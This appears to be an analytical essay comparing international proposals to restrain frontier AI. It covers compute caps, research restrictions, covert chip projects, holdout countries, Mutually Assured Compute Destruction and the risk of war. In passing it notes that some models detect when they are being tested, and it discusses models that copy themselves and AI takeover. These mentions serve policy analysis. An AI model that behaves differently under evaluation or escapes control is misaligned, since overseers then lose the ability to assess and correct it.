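*The Closing Window* lists better algorithms as one of 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. In it, Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement, examines what could make the regime in that draft impossible or far harder to establish by the time governments wanted it.

| Kind of development | What could happen | Can governments reverse it? |
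|---|---|---|
| Lost track of hardware | Chips spread to unknown places, chip production spreads, owners defeat the monitoring | With difficulty, except for the monitoring, which they can repair |
| Weaker training limits | Better algorithms, new paradigms, training across many small sites, failed research restrictions | Almost impossible for better algorithms and new paradigms |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or loses control of one that can copy itself | Almost impossible |
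| Lost political support | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement, a changed balance of power | Mostly yes, though dependence and a changed balance of power are difficult |

These developments can cause one another. In Barnett's map of the links, eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to someone training a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor small clusters too, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

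Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because a government would have no way to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips.

Barnett does not estimate when governments will lose this ability or how likely this is. His conclusions depend on the assumptions that existing models are safe enough to keep using, that training will continue to need far more hardware than running a model does, and that governments want a high degree of certainty that nobody anywhere is cheating. He acknowledges that his measures are less useful to a government that would accept much less certainty, such as one that relied mainly on legal liability.

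Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can recognize a point of no return in advance. This is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden. For example, governments could require new chips to report their location, steer small customers toward renting compute instead of buying chips, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspectors. It is a weaker argument for an immediate halt, since the same uncertainty would have justified a halt in any earlier year. Barnett doesn't claim otherwise, and describes his recommendations as groundwork for restraint that governments may never need.

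### Lowering the limits and restricting research

To keep up with threefold annual progress, the authorities under MIRI's draft would have to lower the training cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster people may keep unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to one in two and a half years. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, but Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

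They therefore want to restrict research too, although they call this "normally a bad idea". The restrictions wouldn't have to stop progress completely. For a thousandfold margin to last ten years, the compute needed must fall no more than twofold a year. The limit is 1.4-fold a year for 20 years and about 1.26-fold for 30. If the compute needed now falls threefold a year, research would have to slow to about two-thirds of its present pace for the margin to last ten years, a third for 20 years and a fifth for 30. If it now falls sixteenfold a year, research would have to slow to a quarter, an eighth and a twelfth of its present pace.

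In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a ban with credible enforcement would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because investors would leave and most people obey the law. He calls this guess speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, even a reduction to 10 percent would extend the margin from 6.3 years to 63 at the threefold rate, and from 2.5 years to 25 at the sixteenfold rate. That assumption is optimistic, because the people who carried on might be the most capable or determined, and AI systems could replace some of those who stopped.

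### Checking that nobody does forbidden research

Monitoring chips is a poor way to detect research. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep up to 16 outside monitored sites. Inspectors would therefore also have to watch people, organizations and large training runs.

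Scher lists 28 possible measures. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with organizations that governments already know about, and five with the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

The number of people who could contribute to frontier research is manageable for now. Scher puts it at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview these people, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff. Governments could also reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

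A company with many such researchers would have to declare itself and submit its research plans in advance. An AI system would then screen its code and experiment logs, and report to inspectors only if it found forbidden work. Inspectors could also be based at the company permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's have been at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. If the agreement also covered research on better chips, the few firms that make chip design software and the few advanced chip factories could check new designs.

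Scher considers it especially valuable for inspectors to check the training code run on monitored clusters for methods that weren't known before the ban. Suppose a secret group discovers a better training method on eight chips. To get much benefit from it, the group needs a large cluster, and most large clusters are monitored, so it would have to submit its code to the inspectors. The discovery would be of little use unless the group also had a hidden data center.

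Unexplained improvements in new models would be a reason to investigate but not proof, because researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well and some models detect when they are being tested.

Keeping the controls effective becomes much harder once AI systems can do AI research. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, not human experts who might reveal it. Scher proposes limits meant to prevent such models, such as restricting programming code to 5 percent of training data and capping scores on tests of AI research skill. But he admits that nobody can currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

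Research restrictions seem easiest to verify at known companies in cooperating countries and hardest to verify in small groups elsewhere. Gaps in verification may matter less than they would for a training cap, because one violation of a cap could produce a dangerous system, while research restrictions can still work despite some cheating if overall progress slows enough. The exception is a single discovery that makes compute limits irrelevant.

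Scher warns that governments could also use the restrictions for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He leaves open which research to ban. That choice matters because the same experiment can improve both a medical tool and a general model.

### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project would instead have companies publish their research, which would let governments see and ban worrying methods but also give those methods to anyone with hidden chips. The project therefore hopes companies will concentrate on methods that work well only at large scale, which would help the monitored data centers and be of little use to anyone else. Its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists how to encourage this as an open question, along with how much a limit on large experiments would slow algorithmic progress. If the limit wouldn't slow progress much, the project says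 governments may need another method, such as limiting total compute.

A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread argued for penalizing people who share advances. Most progress in AI has come from people giving ideas away, as Google did when it published the transformer. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if they had political support.

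Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were present in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then use it in secret. Keeping the algorithm secret would stop small groups from getting it, but not the two governments with the largest hidden stocks of chips.

Publishing methods, as Plan A proposes, lets everyone see how fast the limits are eroding. Under secrecy, officials might not realize that a cap had become too high. But publication also helps latecomers catch up faster, which speeds up some of the erosion.

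### Limiting the chips that researchers use

Governments could also slow research by limiting the supply of chips, as Plan A* would. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as partly dependent on compute, so in its model a chip shortage slows algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

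If the same ratio applied to ordinary algorithmic progress, the thousandfold margin would last about 38 years instead of 6.3 if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 15 years instead of 2.5 if they improved sixteenfold. The 15 to 30 years that supporters of Plan A* expect to gain is therefore plausible. But the ratio comes from a model of research by AI systems, and nobody has tested it on research by people. Many innovations also took fewer than eight chips, so a shortage would probably leave a lot of small-scale work unaffected.

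Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, calls Plan A's growing stock of chips "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect the chips to dangerous research if the rules broke down. Limiting chips would answer this criticism. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A with less compute might be easier to enforce.

### Could a new kind of AI need little compute?

The erosion formula describes gradual improvement in the kind of AI that companies build today. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a different kind of AI is the greater danger. In his view, progress toward human-level AI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Once someone develops this new kind, he expects tens of thousands of people or groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, at which point caps, registers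 and inspectors would come too late.

The human brain suggests that today's training methods are far from the physical limit of efficiency. One common estimate puts the brain's processing at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100. Over the first 30 years of life, that adds up to about 10^24 operations, the same as MIRI's training cap. The estimate is very rough, and evolution did much of the brain's "training" before birth. Scher and colleagues also think other paradigms would probably need far less compute, and say the agreement they propose would fail if one of them worked.

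Defenders of Plan A reply that most algorithmic gains depend on scale. One participant in the discussion thread estimated the share at about 90 percent. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. If large runs benefit most, a small unmonitored cluster gains less from new methods than the formula assumes, and the limits stay effective longer.

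*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes an improvement that a small group could hardly have discovered and would have gained little from. Until 2022, developers used the wrong formula for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The mistake probably went unnoticed because it didn't matter much until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of very expensive runs.

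The evidence for the 90 percent figure is limited. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, although the field has produced more than 40. Researchers used only a handful of chips to develop half of the innovations in two models, but this does not necessarily contradict the figure, because a method can take little compute to discover and still help only in a large run. A small group could find such a method without being able to use it.

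However, a study of past innovations can't rule out a new paradigm, because those innovations all improved the existing one. The reply gives reason to think today's methods are less likely to gradually become dangerous on small clusters, but it is little evidence for or against Byrnes's main claim.

Byrnes's view would gain support if a small group trained a model from scratch with, say, 10^22 FLOP, without using a larger model's outputs, and the model matched a recent frontier system across a wide range of tasks. It would also gain support if a small model learned new skills from about as little experience as a person needs. The reply would be stronger if tests of the other innovations showed that most of them help mainly at large scale, or if companies that lost access to large clusters stopped making progress.

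Researchers can measure at any time how much known methods depend on scale, but a new paradigm would come with less warning. Its clearest sign would be a working system, perhaps one that anyone could copy, so ten years without such a sign would be only weak reassurance.

### How long each plan expects to need its controls

The plans differ greatly in how much progress in algorithms and chips their controls must withstand. The table gives each plan's stated lifetime, what people are supposed to achieve in that time, and how the plan deals with better algorithms.

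| Plan | Lifetime of the controls | What should be finished | Response to better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Proven alignment methods, protection against misuse, a monitored global AI project | Lower limits and restrict research |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | International institutions and AI that is safe by design | Ban AI systems that improve AI |
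| *Keep the Future Human* | No fixed end | Guarantees that a system is safe | Lower the cap |
| MAGIC | No stated end | A safety proof for each new model | Lower the cap and vet research |
| Plan A | About ten years, to 2040 | Alignment good enough to hand AI control of nuclear weapons | Publish research and ban some methods |
| Plan S | 3 to 5 years, or more than 25 | Better preparation for advanced AI | Halt frontier development |
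| Plan A* | 15 to 30 years | Not stated | Restrict the supply of chips |
| Aschenbrenner's national project | As long as the race | Alignment, using part of a one- or two-year lead | Develop them first |
| Amodei | A year or two of delay | More alignment research before AI reaches critical abilities | Replace compute thresholds with capability tests |

Falling compute requirements are little threat to a delay of one or two years. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls only ninefold in two years. Over 20 years it would fall 3.5-billion-fold, and a training run that needed 10^27 FLOP at the start would take about five minutes on a single H100 at peak speed. Progress may well reach limits long before then. Still, any plan that needs a compute cap for 20 years depends on either such limits or effective restrictions on research, so its research rules matter at least as much as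 its FLOP limit.

The AI Futures Project does not treat 2040 as a firm end date for Plan A. According to the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the pause at expert level can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, expects any agreement between countries that don't trust each other to fail once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI. He thinks cheap measures could delay that point, but preventing it might take authoritarian-looking controls or slower economic growth. On his view, the pause could outlast 2040 only if algorithms and chips improved slowly until then.

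Alexander also thinks waiting is risky even if the controls hold. While alignment research reduces the danger from AI, risk keeps accumulating from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might help prevent. At some point, further delay would do more harm than good. He expects it to take decades to reach that point, somewhat longer than the controls would remain effective. Kokotajlo is less optimistic about alignment research. He thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well, but he doesn't expect them to solve it in time.

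## Responding to covert projects, holdouts and the collapse of an agreement

Even if the limits keep pace with better algorithms and chips, an agreement can still fail. A member can cheat in secret, a country can refuse to join, or the parties can walk away. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team gave about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would build AI on the level of the top human experts before 2040 without getting caught. The team considers a collapse much more likely, with about a 50 percent chance that the deal will dissolve or badly degrade by then.

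### How many chips a cheat could hide

A covert project develops AI on chips hidden from an agreement's inspectors. One branch of *AI 2040* follows a Chinese one. The AI Futures Project assumes this project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. But *AI 2040* also expects governments to find only 98.5 percent of all chips, which would leave 3 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, six times as many as the covert project has.

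The larger number appears to be an upper limit on everything the search could miss, including chips held by smugglers and small companies. The smaller one is an assumption about what a government could bring together in a single project. The AI Futures Project also estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, so the top of the range almost reaches the missing 1.5 percent. The median estimate is 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. The branch therefore describes a fairly small project, and China might hide several times as many chips.

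In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also applies the 1.5 percent to China's chips alone, which gives a much smaller number. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organization Forethought, puts China's share of compute before the deal at 8 percent. That would be 16 million of the 200 million chips, and 1.5 percent of 16 million is 240,000.

### Why a covert project would need more than a decade

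Plan A stops training about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. The covert project in the branch seems to match the top human experts only in about 2043 and to reach superintelligence in 2044. A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread asked why one year of work should take more than ten years.

One of the authors argued that progress depends heavily on compute, and that a covert project would have very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million chips would be doing AI research when the deal began. The team estimates that even a skilled cheat would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal.

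A rough calculation shows how this leads to a decade or more. If a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a thirtyfold cut would slow it by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 6^1.48 ≈ 14

At that rate, a year of work takes 14 years, so a project that starts in 2030 finishes in 2044. The paper's own model is more detailed, but this estimate agrees with the dates in the branch. Across the paper's range for the slowdown, 3.5 to 8 times, the project would take from 6 to 22 years.

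The result also depends on how many chips the cheating party has hidden. The table assumes the thirtyfold gap applies to the project with 500,000 chips, which means a leading lab had 15 million.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock in 2029 | A leading lab's advantage | Time to do one year of the lab's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 30 times | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 10 times | 6 years |
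| 3 million | 1.5% | 5 times | 3.5 years |

Alexander's statement that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" therefore fits the project in the branch, or one with 1.5 percent of China's chips, but not one with 1.5 percent of the world's chips, which could finish well before 2040.

A covert project also couldn't easily use the expert-level AI systems in the whitesites for its research, because inspectors would monitor what those systems were doing. It would need a secret source of new chips as the old ones wore out. According to the paper, someone would very likely detect a project of this size.

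Participants disagreed about whether either government would try to cheat. One expected both to be too afraid of AI, at least in a world where they had agreed to something as drastic as Plan A. Another replied that each would still gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the other's, so a more frightened government would ask for a lower ceiling and cheat on that one. The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would benefit from cheating. That is true, but Plan A is meant to work between governments that don't count on each other to do so.

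### Could published research help the cheat?

Plan A accepts that a covert project would benefit from some of the research that companies have to publish, and gives this as one of its main reasons for preferring growth through chips.

A little useful progress each year would upset the schedule. If published methods made the hidden chips twice as effective every year, 500,000 of them would be equivalent to 16 million after five years, slightly more than the leading lab had before the deal. With a 1.4-fold improvement each year, this would take about ten years. The plan therefore works only if regulators hold down algorithmic progress, or if most of the new methods don't help on a small cluster.

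Forethought also points out that the methods governments banned would accumulate in public, so a party that cheated could adopt all of them at once without repeating the research. Governments would already have identified the most powerful methods.

Forethought suggests some ways to reduce such leaks in a plan that relies more on software. Developers could favor algorithms that need huge amounts of compute, keep their work more secret, and design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. The first and third measures would also suit Plan A. More secrecy would conflict with that plan's requirement to publish, so adopting it would mean giving up some public scrutiny.

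### Countries that refuse to join

A single country outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint useless by building a superintelligence. MIRI argues that the agreement can still work without every country joining if its members control the chips.

If the United States, China and their close allies joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make modern AI chips, because the coalition would include all the important suppliers. The outsider couldn't secretly rent compute from members either, since inspectors would check what members' data centers were running. The chips it already owned would gradually break or become obsolete. MIRI considers it vital that all countries with large stocks of chips join, and expects most of them would do so because they depend on trade with the United States or China.

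This argument is better against large projects than against small ones. A country with 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, but only a month to exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. To enforce the cap in non-member countries that didn't admit inspectors, the coalition would have to find and remove even quite small clusters. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks a country with little compute would need many years to develop them.

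Holdout countries could weaken the agreement without building superintelligence themselves. Companies could move forbidden research there, and a few experienced researchers could greatly strengthen a foreign project by emigrating. Firms that ignored the safety rules could sell cheaper AI services, giving firms in member countries a reason to lobby against the agreement.

Under MIRI's draft, coalition members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach, host or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, so that a rogue state would have to offer more to recruit them.

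Most of the pressure on governments would be economic. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer countries would get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs covered. Outsiders would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and members could ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

If a country appeared to be moving toward superintelligence anyway, the coalition would first impose sanctions and then use cyberattacks to disrupt the project. After that, it could seize or disable the hardware, and in extreme cases destroy it. The coalition could also take these "protective actions" against its own members. If there was a credible concern about a member, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours.

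MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments respond to a country that pursues a forbidden technology. North Korea is a discouraging example, because it built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world could survive that outcome, but by MIRI's reasoning it couldn't survive the equivalent in AI. Iran fits the argument better, since other countries have repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear program. MIRI's plan would therefore have to rely more on sabotage than on sanctions to stop a determined government.

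A country that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralize its large chip clusters and anything else useful for building superintelligence. The coalition could still act against it afterwards if it joined the race. These terms might work for a small member. But if the United States or China left to race, it would have little reason to disable its own chips first, and the rest of the coalition might be unable to force it to.

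### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Forethought has estimated how much Plan A's extra chips would speed up a race that resumed after a collapse. It calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. It assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would then take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

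The plan includes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, which is meant to deter cheating. It puts almost all American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada so that each country can destroy the other's. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If China detected that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centers. The United States could do the same to China. Carrying out the threat would prevent a race with the enormous stock of chips built under the deal.

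Forethought doubts that this would work, partly because the intelligence explosion might already be over if governments took several days to detect a violation. A country that cheated could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centers, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or send troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centers.

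A third AI power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe on its own, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy the data centers it could not reach.

Forethought is most concerned that a government might decide not to act. Plan A depends on China destroying American data centers if the United States cheats, but the United States would destroy China's in return. That threat would discourage China from attacking, just as the threat of retaliation holds countries back under nuclear deterrence.

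China would also harm its own position. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. Each would also keep some chips in reserve where its rival couldn't destroy them. These reserves would be split 80, 8 and 12 percent, the same proportions as before the deal. If both sides destroyed everything they could reach, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

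The economic damage could be even harder to accept. A country whose factories and robots survived could soon build new data centers, so the two governments would have to destroy the factories and robots too. By the late 2030s, these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls that cost it far less.

It proposes that governments program reliable AI systems to bomb the data centers after a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would leave nobody to question a false alarm, and a mistaken attack could destroy most of the economy in both countries.

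Forethought instead leans toward limiting chips at first and letting software improve slowly. If this turned out to be unsafe, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to give up data centers and factories that people had come to depend on. The AI Futures Project also wants to be able to reverse course, so the disagreement is about whether governments would really destroy the chips. Nvidia's success suggests this would be difficult even at today's much smaller scale.

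How much Plan A's extra chips add to the risk depends on how dangerous the situation would be without a deal. Forethought says that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster would add little risk. But if the risk was 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could make the situation much worse.

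### The earlier idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed a similar form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*, rivals would sabotage any country that tried to dominate AI alone, and might use spies, cyberattacks or physical strikes on data centers.

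MAIM doesn't require an agreement, since it describes what rivals would do to protect themselves. Plan A makes the same threat part of a treaty, under which both sides arrange their data centers in advance to be easier to destroy. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes the argument for encouraging MAIM, which is that if no country could build superintelligence alone without being sabotaged, developers would have to proceed on terms that rivals at least tacitly accepted. Under this argument, progress would be slower, and no single country or company would dominate the others.

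The first version of Plan A didn't mention MAIM. Hendrycks complained in the AI Futures Project's thread that he had pointed this out before publication, and said the omission would count as plagiarism in any other context. A team member apologized for the oversight and promised to add a footnote.

### What would remain after ten years

If the deal is as likely to fail as Plan A says, the situation after its collapse matters almost as much as the plan itself. The table compares MIRI's halt, Plan A and the proposal to dismantle the chip industry, assuming each agreement collapses after ten years.

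| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Dismantled chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips in monitored sites, mostly ready to use | About 10,000 times as much as in 2030, or only the reserves if governments carry out the threat | Very little |
| AI systems | Little better than when the halt began | As capable as top human experts | Old models, with few chips to run them |
| Alignment research | Ten years, mostly by people | Several years by enormous numbers of expert-level AIs | Ten years by people with little compute |
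| Time before a new race produces superintelligence | Similar to before the halt, or shorter if there are more chips | Possibly less than a day with all the chips | Probably 10 to 20 years |

Once MIRI's halt ended, companies would resume roughly where they had stopped. If enforcement had cut research to a tenth of its former pace, a ten-year halt would have allowed only about one year of algorithmic progress. But companies might have much more hardware than before, because the draft agreement monitors new chips without ending their production. The main gain would be whatever people had learned about alignment during the halt.

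If the agreement collapsed, Plan A would leave people with the most alignment research but potentially the least time to use it. Forethought also worries that China might win the new race. By then, China would have nearly caught up in chips and would know every published algorithm. If neither side destroyed the other's data centers, China's stronger industry might let it overtake the United States. Forethought considers this a smaller danger than AI takeover, and thinks Plan A reduces the risk of takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

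The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry hoped that the race wouldn't restart for a very long time, and imagined the great powers of 2126 being as friendly as France and Germany are now. One of Plan A's authors described a less hopeful possibility, in which negotiations are still dragging on in 2040 and a covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The commenter replied that the project's AI would still have no robot economy or large data centers to take over, and would have to build them where others could see and bomb them.

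Which plan would leave the world better off depends on when the agreement collapses. If Plan A failed in 2033, there would be a hundred times as much compute as in 2030, but the long period of research by expert-level AIs would barely have begun, so MIRI's halt would leave the world safer. If Plan A failed in 2039, those AIs might already have solved alignment, and the world could be much better prepared than after ten years of halted development.

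### Could enforcement start a war?

All these agreements ultimately depend on a threat to destroy hardware. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* argues that MAIM is unrealistic, and that racing to build AI already gives countries a reason to strike a competitor's data centers first. It proposes making AI systems harder to attack instead. That is nearly the opposite of Plan A, which deliberately makes data centers easy to destroy.

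Scher and colleagues accept that enforcement might include narrowly targeted airstrikes, but only after all diplomacy has failed. They think the option is necessary because some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them, and won't stop merely because others are afraid. Similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated, but their draft agreement states it openly so that governments know what would provoke an attack. It also requires a review after any attack to check that nobody has abused the rule.

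Clear rules make a misunderstanding less likely. The threat of an airstrike is also fairly believable against a small country that has no nuclear weapons and few allies. Against the United States or China, an airstrike could lead to a nuclear war. MIRI answers that an unaligned superintelligence would be even worse, but this justifies the risk only for a government that is confident about the danger. A country that wanted to cheat might doubt that its rival was confident enough to attack.

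Putting data centers in remote areas would reduce the number of people killed in a strike. That would make the threat of a strike more believable, but it could also tempt a government to attack on weak evidence.

The danger of a mistaken attack would probably be greatest in the later years of Plan A. MIRI's proposal to escalate gradually from sanctions to force assumes that a forbidden project takes long enough for sanctions to have some effect. If an intelligence explosion could finish in less than a day, a government that suspected cheating would have to decide within hours whether to bomb the data centers.
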